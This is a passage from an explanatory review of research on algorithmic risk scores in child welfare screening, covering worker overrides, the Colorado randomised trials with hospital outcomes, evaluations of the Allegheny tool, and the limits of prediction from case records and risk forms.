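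A narrower gap does not prove that workers know something the model misses, because the gap shrinks whenever decisions depend less on the score, whatever takes its place. If staff had followed the 15-point rule in 40 percent of cases and tossed a coin in the rest, the gap would have been 40 percent of 17.9, or about 7 points, which is about the same as the actual gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff decisions tracked the score and caught its errors, but the gap alone can't show that. It is also almost the same as before the tool arrived, so staff may largely have carried on as they were. Nobody knows how much of either gap reflects real differences in children's needs. A score can also correct workers' decisions, as in a Colorado trial, *Better Together?*, where access to one reduced racial disproportion in investigations of low-risk children.

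If the workers' adjustments reflected good information, their decisions should also have been more accurate than the score alone. Cheng and colleagues counted a screen-in as correct if the child was placed outside the home within two years or someone made another referral within two months, and a screen-out as correct if neither happened. In the original data, the score alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and the staff for 46.5 percent. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4 and 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the analysis shows that either was more accurate.

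The main difficulty, which better data would not solve, is that the researchers had to judge the rule by what happened after staff did the opposite. When the rule would have sent an investigator but staff screened the child out, nobody visited, which probably made removal less likely and another referral more likely.

### What screeners knew, and what they got wrong about the tool

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), which draws on the same visits to the hotline, looks at where the workers' extra information came from. Much of it came from phone calls. One family's score seemed high mainly because the father's record counted towards it. The screener knew that the father was in jail and had no contact with the child, and found no other sign of danger, so the referral was screened out. In another case the score was low, but the caller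 raised concerns about a relative whose stay with the family was not in the tool's data.

These are the workers' best examples because the formula lacked a specific fact that someone could check and that bore directly on the child's safety. Cheng and colleagues observed a similar decision about a family with a score of 20. A judge had asked the agency to look into the home, but the screener thought a visit would achieve nothing because the child was already in custody.

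Other judgements depended more on interpretation. Screeners attributed some high scores to separated parents reporting each other out of spite. They may often have been right, but a parent in a bitter custody dispute can also be telling the truth. In another case, a friend accused a mother of four of using drugs and neglecting the children. The screener considered the score of 11 low but recommended an investigation because the case also involved young children, earlier truancy and serious dental problems. With only one or two of these factors, the screener would have recommended screening the case out. The screener was in effect adding up risk factors and comparing the total with a threshold. This is a sensible way to decide, but a formula does the same, so the screener's advantage was knowing about the drug allegation and the dental problems.

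A worker who corrects a score needs to know that a fact matters and that the score doesn't already account for it. Kawakami and colleagues found that staff were much less reliable on the second point. Many believed that a larger family meant a higher score. More parents or alleged perpetrators did raise it, but more children lowered it. So a screener who takes a few points off a score of 16 because the family has five children is correcting in the wrong direction. Some staff thought welfare records still affected the score, though the county had removed them from the formula in November 2018. One screener said that the allegation made no difference, then added new allegations to a referral and saw the score rise.

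The opposite mistake is to count a fact twice. The formula already gives some weight to records of substance abuse treatment, so a worker who treats a family as riskier than its score suggests because of such a record may be counting it again.

The county was partly responsible for this confusion. It told staff little about the formula because it feared they would enter data to get the score they wanted. Staff experimented instead. They left a relative out and ran the tool again, or bet on the result. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data.

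Workers and the tool also assessed different risks. The tool estimates the chance of removal within two years, while screeners asked whether the child was safe now, for instance whether there was food in the fridge. A worker can therefore disagree with the score without having better information about removal. Some staff found the longer-term estimate a useful supplement, but others thought it had little to do with their decision.

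### When workers describe their own habits

After imagining four ways Molly could use a score, Snow interviewed practitioners in children's services in the United Kingdom. *From satisficing to artificing* (Snow, 2021) reports that they most often combined the tool's advice with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". Ignoring the tool was the next most common practice, and deferring to it was rare. In slides on the project, *Decision-Making in the Age of the Algorithm*, Snow reports that more than a third ignored the tool and warns that the study was small.

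The slides also report that "bias persists". Interviews are a poor way to measure bias, because hardly anyone would describe their own judgement as prejudiced.

Workers can also be wrong about how much a score affects them. One Allegheny screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the score had never changed their recommendation. Later, as a researcher watched, the screener switched from screen-out to screen-in after seeing a high score and explained, "I have to recommend it", although the score was not high enough for a mandatory screen-in. Several staff felt pressure not to disagree with the score too often, because an analytics team held monthly meetings about overrides. Some supervisors admitted to sending investigators against their own judgement.

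### The Colorado meetings

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by studying word-for-word transcripts of real screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. The county filmed 52 meetings and properly saved 41 of the recordings, which cover 207 referrals. In a randomised trial under way at the time, the county randomly assigned which teams could see a risk score.

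The teams spent about twelve minutes on each referral. They reviewed the family's history, read the new report and discussed what to do. Teams with access to the score looked it up only after this discussion, and had instructions to weigh it before making the final decision.

The score predicted removal on the same 20-point scale as Allegheny's. The formula used 460 predictors from child welfare and public benefits records, but nothing from the caller's current report. Two families with identical histories would get the same score even if one caller described a missed lunch and the other a broken arm.

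When the score matched a team's view, the team said something like "sounds about right" and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case of anyone criticising a score that matched their own view.

Scores in the middle annoyed workers. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another found such scores "useless". A team that couldn't decide about a complicated referral looked up the score, got an 8, and didn't find it helpful. But the screen also showed the removal rate for each score, which was under 5 percent for every score below 9. The 8 was therefore fairly clear evidence that removal was unlikely. The workers missed this because they discussed the score but not the percentage.

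When a score disagreed with them, workers explained why it was wrong, and their explanations fell into three groups.

Some workers thought the score relied too heavily on a family's history. One team decided to investigate because a child had been hurt in a fight with the mother. A worker guessed that without the parent's earlier record the score "would be a 1", since the tool had no information about the injury. Another team screened out a family with a score of 19 because the concerns about drugs and alcohol were old and the agency had already investigated them.

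Workers suspected that the formula gave too much weight to alcohol. They cared little about a parent's drinking or an old drink-driving charge unless it endangered the child, for instance because the parent drove the child while drunk. In one report, the parents had been sober for two weeks, and the team attributed the high score to alcohol.

Workers considered context that the model missed. They trusted a report from a nurse or police officer more than one from an adult in the middle of a divorce. They knew which families already had help, and gave that as the reason for four screen-outs. In one case, they thought the score reflected old allegations against a parent the child did not stay with overnight, when the person who mattered was a new step-parent.

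Having given their explanation, they nearly always kept their decision. Eiermann and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a screen-in change with each point on the scale:

log(odds of screen-in) = *a* + *b* × score

They found *b* = −0.02 with a standard error of 0.04, so the estimate is well within the range that chance would produce if the score and the decision were unrelated. (The *p*-value was 0.72.)

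They found only two referrals in which a high score changed the outcome, both times by making people look harder at facts they already had. In one, a team was about to screen out an allegation of physical abuse because crucial information was missing. After seeing a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts and urged the others to think again. In the other, the team had planned to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral, but a score of 20 made a worker uncomfortable with that plan. The team alerted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed a single investigation.

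### Two readings of the transcripts

The transcripts can support the workers. A screening decision is mostly about the report, which the formula did not use, so workers who said that it had missed an injury were right. Even at a score of 20, the predicted chance of removal was 35 percent, which meant that most of the highest-scoring children were likely to stay at home. The procedure also required teams to form a view before they looked at the score, so any argument against the score came after the decision, even when it rested on facts that the team had already discussed.

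The formula did not use the report in any case, but a sceptic would point out that workers brought this up only when they disagreed with the score. Some of their explanations were also wrong. They often put a high score down to a parent's criminal record, which was on the teams' own screens but not among the 460 predictors. In one of the guessing games that teams played before looking up a score, a worker guessed 8 and learned that the answer was 15. The worker asked whether the family had any history, heard that it was "not too bad", and said, "I'm gonna stick with 8." If the worker had thought the score contained any information, the guess would have moved at least a little.

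Both readings can be true of the same meeting, since a team may cite a real gap in the model and still have made the same decision without it. The failure to criticise scores that agree with the team is weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems, because with twelve minutes for each family there is little point in examining a score that would not change the decision. But a score of 19 that comes entirely from old allegations is weak evidence of whether today's report is true. A team that dismisses such a score when it disagrees, and feels reassured by it when it agrees, will end up more confident than the evidence allows.

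The regression can't distinguish between the readings either, because the estimate is imprecise with so few referrals. A standard error of 0.04 gives a 95 percent range for *b* of roughly −0.10 to 0.06. For a score ten points higher, the odds of a screen-in could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.8 times as large, so a modest link could have gone undetected. Finding no link at all is also odd, since the teams had read much of the same history that the formula used. In Allegheny, staff had screened in the highest-scoring referrals more often than others before they could see the scores. Either the Douglas County teams gave the family's past very little weight, or they gave it more and the sample was too small to show it.

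There are other reasons for caution. The teams knew that researchers would study the recordings, they had only just started using the tool, and the county has since changed both the tool and the meetings. Most importantly, the transcripts end with the decision, so they can't show whether the children teams screened out with a score of 19 were safe.

To find out whether workers know what the model misses, an agency would have to follow up its overrides and count how many turned out well, as Meehl proposed. A worker can be good at spotting the model's errors and still lower the total number of good decisions. If teams wrote down their main concern before they saw the score, the agency could also separate the facts that shaped a decision from those raised only to defend it, and check whether overrides based on each turned out equally well.

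Allegheny already has some of the material in the reasons supervisors write for their overrides. The workers who spoke to Kawakami and colleagues found writing these tedious and doubted that anyone used them. One said that when they did get an answer, it was usually someone "explaining to you why the score is actually right".

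## What happened when workers were given risk scores

In a larger trial elsewhere in Colorado, the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills tracked how children fared after the decision by matching them to hospital records. Their paper, *Better Together?* (revised February 2026), is the strongest evidence so far on whether a risk score helps workers protect children. They conclude that the score helped, even though the teams did not follow it.

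### How the trial worked

The trial ran for 17 months, from November 2020 to March 2022, in one of Colorado's largest counties. Three or four teams met each weekday morning to go through new referrals. Each team had about five members, drawn from about 170 workers. They looked up the family's history, took notes in a shared document and had to agree on a decision. They investigated about 30 percent of referrals, compared with roughly half nationally.

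The tool was closely related to those in Allegheny and Douglas counties and also scored the risk of removal on a scale of 1 to 20. A score of 15 meant a 14 percent chance of removal, and a score of 20 meant 48 percent. The formula relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and used nothing from the new allegation. Workers could already look up nearly all the information the formula used, so the score added only a summary, weighted according to outcomes in about 500,000 earlier records.

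Software randomly assigned households to have scores available or not. After the team heard the report, someone, usually the supervisor, entered the referral number, and the screen showed any available scores. Teams didn't have to look at the scores or act on them. They wrote the score down in 73 percent of the cases where one was available, and may have looked at it in more.

A family that was reported again kept its original assignment. Many families are reported more than once, so if each referral had meant a new draw, most of the frequently reported families would have received a score at some point, and the two groups would have become hard to tell apart.

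The analysis covers 4,681 children, 2,098 of them in the group without scores. Across the state, Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of hospital visit that doctors and researchers associate with maltreatment. They started counting 30 days after the referral, because an investigator may send a child to a doctor for an old injury. Hospital records are a better test than later referrals or removals because the people who write them don't work for the agency.

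### What happened to the children

| Type of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children, no score | Change with a score | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 54.3 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit, such as some asthma attacks | 13.7 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 7.9 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
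| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the six results is significant on its own at the usual 0.05 threshold. Injury visits fell 21 percent, to about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. Given the standard error, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 43 percent fall to a 2 percent rise.

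Six separate tests also give chance six opportunities to produce a false result, so Grimon and Mills combined the outcomes into one "harm index". For each child and each kind of visit, they calculated how far the child was from the average of the group without scores:

*z* = (child's visits − average visits) / standard deviation

The index is the average of the six values of *z*, rescaled so that the group without scores had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It gives a rare event, such as a doctor recording maltreatment, the same weight as a common one.

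Children whose teams could see a score had an index 0.05 standard deviations lower (*p* = 0.046). Children whom the agency removed during the trial had an index 0.46 higher than the others, a gap about nine times as large. Total hospital visits hardly changed, so it is unlikely that families were staying away from hospitals. For about 11 percent of the children assigned a score, workers tried to see it but the system failed. Those children fared no better than the group without scores, as one would expect if seeing the score caused the improvement.

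The largest effect was that children with a score available were 60 percent less likely to be among the 1 percent with the most harm (*p* = 0.004). Grimon and Mills had not registered this analysis in advance, and it depends on only about 31 children without a score and 16 with one. It may also explain most of the main result. If those children averaged about six standard deviations above the rest, which is within the range Grimon and Mills report, the difference in their numbers would account for the whole 0.05 fall. When Grimon and Mills counted only whether a child had any visit of each kind, the fall was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. So the tool may have helped a small number of children a great deal and had little effect on the others.

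Giving workers risk scores did not clearly change later referrals or removals. The trial was too small to detect even a large effect on removals. The result for referrals is a little more surprising, since about 61 percent of the children without a score were reported again, a rate that could have fallen substantially.

### How the teams' decisions changed

Teams given risk scores investigated no more families than teams without them, and no more of the high-scoring families. In both groups, a family with a score of 18 was about as likely to get a visit as a family with a score of 5. Teams in Douglas County behaved similarly. State law requires a response to some allegations and rules out investigating others, whatever the family's history. Many high-scoring families also already had an open case or a recent investigation.

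But the teams with a score chose different children. Random assignment gave both groups about the same mix of children in danger, so less harm among the children one group decided not to investigate would mean that its teams were better at recognising who could safely be left alone. The harm index for these children was 0.06 lower when a score was available, although this was significant only at the 10 percent level. Investigators, who did not see the scores, also found injuries on 11 percent of the children they visited from the group with scores and 6 percent of those from the other group.

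Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' notes. When teams had a score, they were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (*p* = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" (*p* = 0.039). Almost all the benefits were among the more complex referrals, whether Grimon and Mills identified these by signs of uncertainty in the notes, discussions of 15 minutes or more, or a recent hospital visit.

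They infer from this that the score saved the teams from adding up a long history, so they could focus on how the new report fitted into it. Suppose a family scores 18 and a teacher reports that a child came to school hungry. The team knows at once that the family has a long history, and can ask what has changed. Perhaps the mother has stopped going to treatment, or a grandparent who used to cook has moved out, neither of which is in the formula.

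This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that decisions improved. A model trained on the notes barely distinguished teams that had a score from teams that didn't, with an AUC of 55 percent. Workers also use words like "prior" when they argue with a score, as the Douglas County teams did when they attributed high scores to old history. Complex cases had more harm to begin with, so harm had more room to fall. Grimon and Mills also concede that they can't rule out the simpler possibility that seeing any number reminds a team to think about the family's past.

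### What the result means for the argument from context

The trial supports the critics' premise. The formula used no information about the allegation, and the teams did well without following it. If they had let the score decide, they would have ignored the caller's account.

The trial is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that such a tool has no place in the decision. The teams without a score came from the same pool of workers, heard the same kinds of report and had access to the same files as the other teams, yet the children they dealt with seem to have come to more harm. So workers can benefit from a model even when they know things that no model contains.

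This trial is also the best evidence for the middle position, that software should inform a person's decision, but it supports only one version of that position. The teams saw a number summarising the family's own records and no past cases, so the trial didn't test whether showing them similar cases would help.

The workers' scepticism may have helped make the tool useful. Before the trial, the county trained them with examples of when to disregard the tool's scores. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse needs an investigation whatever the score, while a child with a long history doesn't need one if the new report describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect. Workers can add context to a score more easily when they know what it already includes, but the Allegheny screeners had to guess how their formula worked.

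### Could the score have done better alone?

Supporters of statistical prediction could reply that the teams would have saved more children by following the score. The county could not test this because the law does not allow decisions to be made by score alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated it. They took the children whose teams had not seen the scores, ranked them by score, and assumed the agency had investigated the top 30 percent, the same share the teams had investigated.

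Where the teams had made the same choice as this rule, the outcome was already on record. For children whom the teams had investigated but the rule would not have, Grimon and Mills assumed that skipping the visit would have done no harm. This is generous to the rule. For children whom only the rule would have investigated, they assumed that a visit reduces harm by some amount *R*, and recalculated the child's harm as

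max(*y* − *R*, *H*)

where *y* is the harm on record and *H* is the lowest possible value. They then tried a range of values for *R*.

For realistic values of *R*, below one standard deviation, the teams with a score did better than this best case for the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract claims that people and algorithm together "would outperform algorithmic automation in efficiency and equity", but the simulation does not establish that for child harm. It shows that automation would probably not have done much better than the teams and, because the assumptions favour the rule, might have done much worse. There was firmer evidence that the rule would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams working without a score.

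A milder reform would be to require investigation at the highest scores. Without the tool, children who scored 20 but whom teams did not investigate had a harm index almost 0.6 above average, so such a rule might have caught some serious cases. With the tool, the figure was about 0.1 (*p* = 0.07 for the difference). Teams with the tool had apparently already found most of the children the rule would catch.

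### Weaknesses of the trial

A *p*-value of 0.046 is just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, so it matters how Grimon and Mills reached it. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists post their plans before they have results, lists many outcomes, including the number of characters that teams typed. Grimon and Mills had specified the six kinds of hospital visit but not how to combine them. They report several alternatives, and all of them show a fall. The *p*-values range from 0.045 to 0.10, so another reasonable choice of index would have left the effect short of significance.

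The random assignment also went wrong twice. In the first months, the software overwrote some families' assignments, so Grimon and Mills dropped 238 children. The attempted repair then caused children with no mother on file to be assigned separately from their siblings, and if any child in the family drew a score, all of them got one. Three such siblings had a one in eight chance of ending up without a score, instead of one in two. Grimon and Mills adjusted for this in their analysis. Also, 80 children in the group without scores later switched groups. If Grimon and Mills assume that none of these children had harmful visits, the assumption least favourable to the tool, the effect falls to 0.04 and the *p*-value rises to 0.10.

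The findings on race are less certain. Only 170 of the 4,681 children were recorded as Black. When teams could not see the score, they were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. When they could see it, that gap nearly disappeared. But some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, and in Grimon and Mills's preregistered analysis, which uses the full 1-to-20 score, the change is not distinguishable from zero.

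The estimates also suggest that the tool cut the gaps in harm for Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children by 55 to 82 percent, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four groups together, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to a problem with a command in their statistical software. Readers who know only the earlier version will have too much confidence in the result.

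The people who built the tool were also involved in the trial. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics developed it, following similar tools in Allegheny and Douglas counties, and the centre supplied the scores and ran the random assignment. The trial is part of a research programme she leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein. Grimon and Mills did not develop the tool, and Princeton University's Center for Health and Wellbeing funded the study. The hospital data came from a separate organisation, which makes bias in the outcomes less likely.

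Finally, the trial covered one county, where 92 percent of residents were white and household incomes were about 15 percent above the national average. Teams there made decisions through discussion, whereas in many agencies one screener and one supervisor decide. Larger teams may have benefited more from the scores, although the trial could not establish that.

If the effect is real, the tool saved more than it cost. It cost about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year after that. Grimon and Mills estimate that it prevented the maltreatment of about 20 children, each of whom would have cost the public at least $62,500, for a total saving of at least $1.25 million. But the figure of 20 comes from the unregistered result about the worst-affected 1 percent, so the savings are much less certain than the costs.

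### Trials and evaluations elsewhere

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran the Douglas County trial, which produced the meeting transcripts. Grimon and Mills say the trial found a small reduction in discussion time and some change in investigation rates, but had too little data to detect effects on children. The pandemic disrupted the trial, and its design made effects harder to find. The county randomised the teams that met on a given day, so a family could have a score at one meeting and none at the next. If half the meetings had access to scores, a family with three referrals would have a seven in eight chance of getting a score at least once.

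Eiermann and colleagues, who studied the transcripts, suggest that the effects were modest because workers discounted any score that conflicted with their own judgment. That may be right for Douglas County, but workers in the larger trial did not bring their decisions closer to the scores either, and those decisions still seem to have improved.

A newer study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), found that the effects of a similar tool faded with time. It examined a large county in the western United States that introduced the tool in December 2021. For technical reasons, teams that met in the morning could see the score and teams that met in the afternoon could not. Across about 130,000 records, each pairing a child with a referral, access to the score led to fewer investigations of low-risk families but did not lead to more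 investigations of high-risk families.

This is weak evidence because the referrals were not assigned at random. Morning teams investigated 48 percent of theirs and afternoon teams 37 percent. The method depends on comparing the two sessions before and after the tool arrived, but the researchers could not tell the sessions apart in the earlier period because the timestamps were unreliable. One of the researchers, Vaithianathan, also develops these tools.

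They argue that a rule based on the score would have done better than the staff, because it predicted removals far better than the staff's decisions did. But a team may send an investigator to check an allegation that, if true, would call for help at home rather than removal.

The evaluations of the Allegheny tool cover many more children but have weaker designs. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children referred before the tool was introduced with about 34,000 referred afterwards, to see whether trends changed at that point. They counted a screen-in as accurate if the investigator took further action or someone reported the child again within 60 days, and a screen-out as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time.

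Screen-ins became more accurate, but part of the gain wore off, and it wore off faster for Black children. Screen-outs may have become slightly less accurate. The share of children investigated stopped falling. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services had also hoped for more consistent decisions, but Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no significant change in consistency among the 11 screeners with enough referrals in both periods.

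A before-and-after study can't separate the tool's effects from those of other changes made during the same period. Around the time it introduced the tool, Allegheny stopped requiring a home assessment for every referred family with a child aged four to six. The small loss of accuracy in screen-outs was mostly in that age group, so this change may have caused it.

The county commissioned a second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), to see whether the revised tool sent more high-risk children to investigators and led to fewer later referrals and removals. A summary of the evaluation, Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023), reports that racial differences in outcomes shrank after the tool and the accompanying policy changes, and that the difference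 in removals may have disappeared. Using a different method, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) also found smaller gaps between Black and white children in screening decisions, and in removals among children the county investigated.

Two of these three researchers lead the programme behind such tools. The racial gap in screen-ins barely changed in Stapleton and colleagues' simpler before-and-after figures. The Allegheny evidence makes it unlikely that the tool greatly widened racial gaps, as many critics had feared it would, but the estimated size of any improvement depends on the method.

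None of these studies used hospital records to compare children before and after the tool was introduced, so they can't confirm the most important finding from Colorado.

Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, the package that Illinois dropped, has the least evidence behind it. There appears to be no published evaluation that compares what happened to children with and without it. According to the technology company CAI's *Predictive analytics in child welfare*, it also does a different job from the other tools, flagging children in cases that are already open.

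Counts of child deaths can't show whether such a tool works, even though preventing deaths is its most obvious aim. An agency that normally expects two deaths a year among the families it serves will have none in about 14 percent of years by chance alone. The deaths that the software missed in Illinois don't prove that it made things worse, because nobody knows how many of those children the staff would have identified without it.

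## How much of a case can be recorded and predicted

The Colorado trials measured what happened when workers saw risk scores, but they don't show how much better those scores could become. Some of what happens to a family depends on events after the referral, which no file can contain. Other facts existed at the time of the referral, but nobody recorded them, or a worker put them in case notes that the software could not use. Better software has changed what agencies can do with those notes.

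### What records could predict in 2020

After 18 months, What Works for Children's Social Care (2020), an English research centre, reported that none of the machine learning models it had tested could accurately predict whether the risks to a child would escalate. Its researchers worked with four local authorities to predict eight outcomes, according to CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021). The models tried to predict, from the point when a social worker had to decide whether and how far to step in, whether the case would get worse. In an interview reported in Community Care's *'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds*, the centre's director, Michael Sanders, said that it was time for the sector "to stop and reflect", and that anyone who thought prediction worked should publish the evidence.

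An American project published the same year had much richer data but little more success. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues organised, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds and their families, such as school grades and eviction. Researchers had followed more than 4,000 families since the child's birth and collected nearly 13,000 variables. The best predictions were still poor, and only slightly better than those of a simple formula with four variables.

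Salganik, Ian Lundberg and others later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. They distinguished the errors that a better model could have avoided from those that no model could avoid with the same data. For families with identical recorded facts, the average squared error of a prediction is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

where *q* is the share of the families who go on to the outcome and *p* is the chance that the model gives them. Take the 100 families with identical records, 30 of whom later lose a child to care. If the model puts the chance at 20 percent, the error is 0.21 + 0.01. A cleverer model can remove only the 0.01. To reduce the 0.21, someone has to record another fact that separates the 30 families from the 70, and some of it will remain whatever they record, because a parent may relapse or a grandmother may die months after the referral.

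Both projects predate the general use of language models, and today's methods would probably get more out of the same data. But the 160 teams used many different methods and ended up with similar predictions, which suggests that the data limited the teams more than their methods did.

Despite these results, some outcomes for families are partly predictable. When one child in a pair is later removed from home and the other isn't, the Allegheny tool gives the removed child the higher score about three times in four. Removal may be easier to predict than school grades or eviction because the agency decides on it after seeing the family's earlier records, and the tool uses many of the same records.

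### What a flag is worth

Even a fairly good tool makes many mistakes when the outcome is rare. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 referrals and 50 of the children later go into care. The tool flags 100 referrals, and 25 of those flags are correct.

| | Removed | Not removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 875 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Three in four of the tool's flags were wrong, and it missed half of the removals. These figures are more useful than its overall accuracy. The vendor could advertise 90 percent accuracy because the tool classified 900 of the 1,000 referrals correctly, but a tool that never flagged anyone would reach 95 percent.

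If the agency visited 100 families at random, it would expect to find five of the 50, so the tool finds five times as many. As with the English model that flagged closed cases, this justifies a closer look but nothing more drastic.

If the tool gave each flagged family a 25 percent chance of removal, and a quarter of them did lose a child, its estimates matched the outcomes. The 75 families who kept their children count as false alarms only if someone reads a 25 percent chance as a prediction that the family will lose a child.

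The other 25 children are among 900 families, so unless the tool can still rank those families usefully, the agency would have to visit about 36 of them for each further removal it found.

### Two meanings of "risk"

The table counts removals, whereas the Allegheny screeners wanted to know whether a child was safe now. When Kawakami and colleagues asked five of the county's workers whether the tool might be predicting a different kind of risk from the one they assessed, all five thought so. The question was rather leading, but one worker pointed out that a high chance of removal doesn't necessarily mean a high chance of harm, or vice versa.

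Another worker gave the example of older teenagers, who may well become involved with the agency but are often in less danger because they spend less time at home. This worker also thought that a parent's contact with mental health services should not automatically count against the family, since keeping up with treatment is a good sign. Part of the complaint rested on the worker's mistaken belief that the tool predicted a family's use of public services.

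The immediate danger to a child can differ greatly from the longer-term risk that a model predicts, as two invented referrals show. A neighbour reports that a man is threatening a mother and her baby with a knife, and the family appears in no database. A nursery reports that a child keeps arriving in dirty clothes, and three of the child's siblings are already in care. The second family will have a much higher score, which may well be right about the next two years, but an investigator has to visit the first family that day.

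This makes the mistakes in the table harder to interpret. Some of the 25 removals that the tool missed might have resulted from problems that arose a year after the call, so a screener who had closed those referrals might have been right at the time. Some of the 75 flagged families who kept their children may have had dangerous homes until a violent partner moved out.

An agency could train a model to predict an outcome closer to immediate danger, such as a serious injury within a month. But such injuries are rare, and doctors can't always tell whether they were accidental.

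People outside the agency can misread these numbers. In May 2023 a four-year-old girl died in Mie Prefecture, Japan, and news reports emphasised that an AI system had given her a "protection rate" of 39 percent. Many people concluded that staff had left her at home because of the software. Kishimoto and Kudo (2025), in *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment*, found that staff had decided against taking her into custody in February 2022, ran the software the next day, and never updated the figure in the 15 months before she died. The 39 percent was the share of past cases with similar answers on the risk form in which staff had taken the child into custody, not her chance of coming to harm.

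### The form and the notes

A caseworker often records the same investigation twice, on a risk form and in case notes. Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, compared the two using data on 2,000 cases from Washington State. The form, the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, rates risk from 0 (none) to 5 (high), and more than 30 states have adopted it. Other researchers had read the notes and converted them into ratings for an earlier project.

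The notes and the form often did not match. For families whose notes described a moderate or higher risk, the table shows how often the same worker had entered "no risk" on the form.

| Risk described in the notes | "No risk" on the form |
|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% |
| Economic hardship | 27.2% |
| Medical evidence of sexual abuse | 25.0% |
| No basic resources | 22.6% |
| Child's poor emotional state | 17.8% |
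| Medical evidence of physical injury | 9.5% |

A model trained only on the forms would treat nearly a third of the homes described as unsafe in the notes as if nobody had seen a problem there.

The largest disagreement went the other way. Among children whose notes indicated no difficulty in protecting themselves, 45 percent were rated at moderate risk or higher on that item of the form. Perhaps workers think it too obvious to write down that a baby can't protect itself.

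These figures don't show which record was right. Saxena and colleagues suggest that workers may have found the form's categories a poor fit, or written their notes later, when they remembered the case differently or the risk had changed. Both records can also be correct when they disagree. A worker may enter a high risk on the form because someone abused a child, and describe no continuing danger in the notes because the mother has since thrown the abuser out. The form's designers wanted to estimate the chance of another report or further abuse, while workers were trying to establish whether abuse had happened. Allegheny had much the same mismatch, although here the workers supplied the ratings themselves.

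Saxena and colleagues also fitted a model to see which of the form's items predicted the overall risk. The parent's cooperation with the agency was among the strongest predictors, and each extra point of concern multiplied the odds of a risky rating by about 1.5. Workers who rated a parent as uncooperative also tended to rate that parent's nurturing and parenting skills as poor. They may have been right, but a worker whose first dealings with a mother went badly may also judge everything she does more harshly. Software trained on these ratings would learn workers' opinions of parents, and other workers would then see those opinions as calculations.

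Case notes are not an easy replacement for risk forms. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which families at a Midwestern agency would get their children back. Their most accurate model using only risk forms relied on a questionnaire about parents' attitudes to raising children. It was right about 86 percent of the time but identified only 16.7 percent of the families whose children did not go home. Most children did go home, so a model could be highly accurate by nearly always predicting a return. A model based on the topics in the case notes identified more of the families whose children did not go home, but still only 35.7 percent.

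The notes therefore did better than the questionnaire, but the comparison probably involved very few families. The 16.7 percent could be one family out of six, and the 35.7 percent could be five out of fourteen. The researchers had also gathered each family's entire history of notes, so some may date from shortly before the decision, which should have made it easier to predict. Moon and colleagues concluded that agencies should use notes to understand cases rather than to forecast how they will end.

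### A test of yes-or-no answers in Japan

The most detailed account of what a checklist leaves out comes from Japan, where child guidance centres can take a child into temporary custody. In 2021 the government began developing a national AI tool for these decisions, at a cost of about 1 billion yen over several years. According to Kishimoto and Kudo, developers trained it on about 5,000 records. Staff answered 91 questions, mostly by marking whether something applied, and the tool returned scores from 0 to 100 for the need for custody and the chance of further abuse.

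The Nomura Research Institute's *How Digital Technology Should Be Used in Child Guidance Centres* (2025), a report in Japanese, describes the final test of a scoring system before its national launch. In September and October 2024, centres run by ten local authorities supplied 100 past cases. Staff re-enacted the emergency meetings where they decide on custody, agreed on the answers and entered them into the system. Senior staff who make these decisions daily then said whether they found the scores reasonable.

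They thought the custody score fitted 37 of the 100 cases, was too low in 41 and was too high in 13. In eight cases the software gave a range too wide to help. The score for further abuse did somewhat better. They thought it fitted 49 cases, was too low in 36 and was too high in seven.

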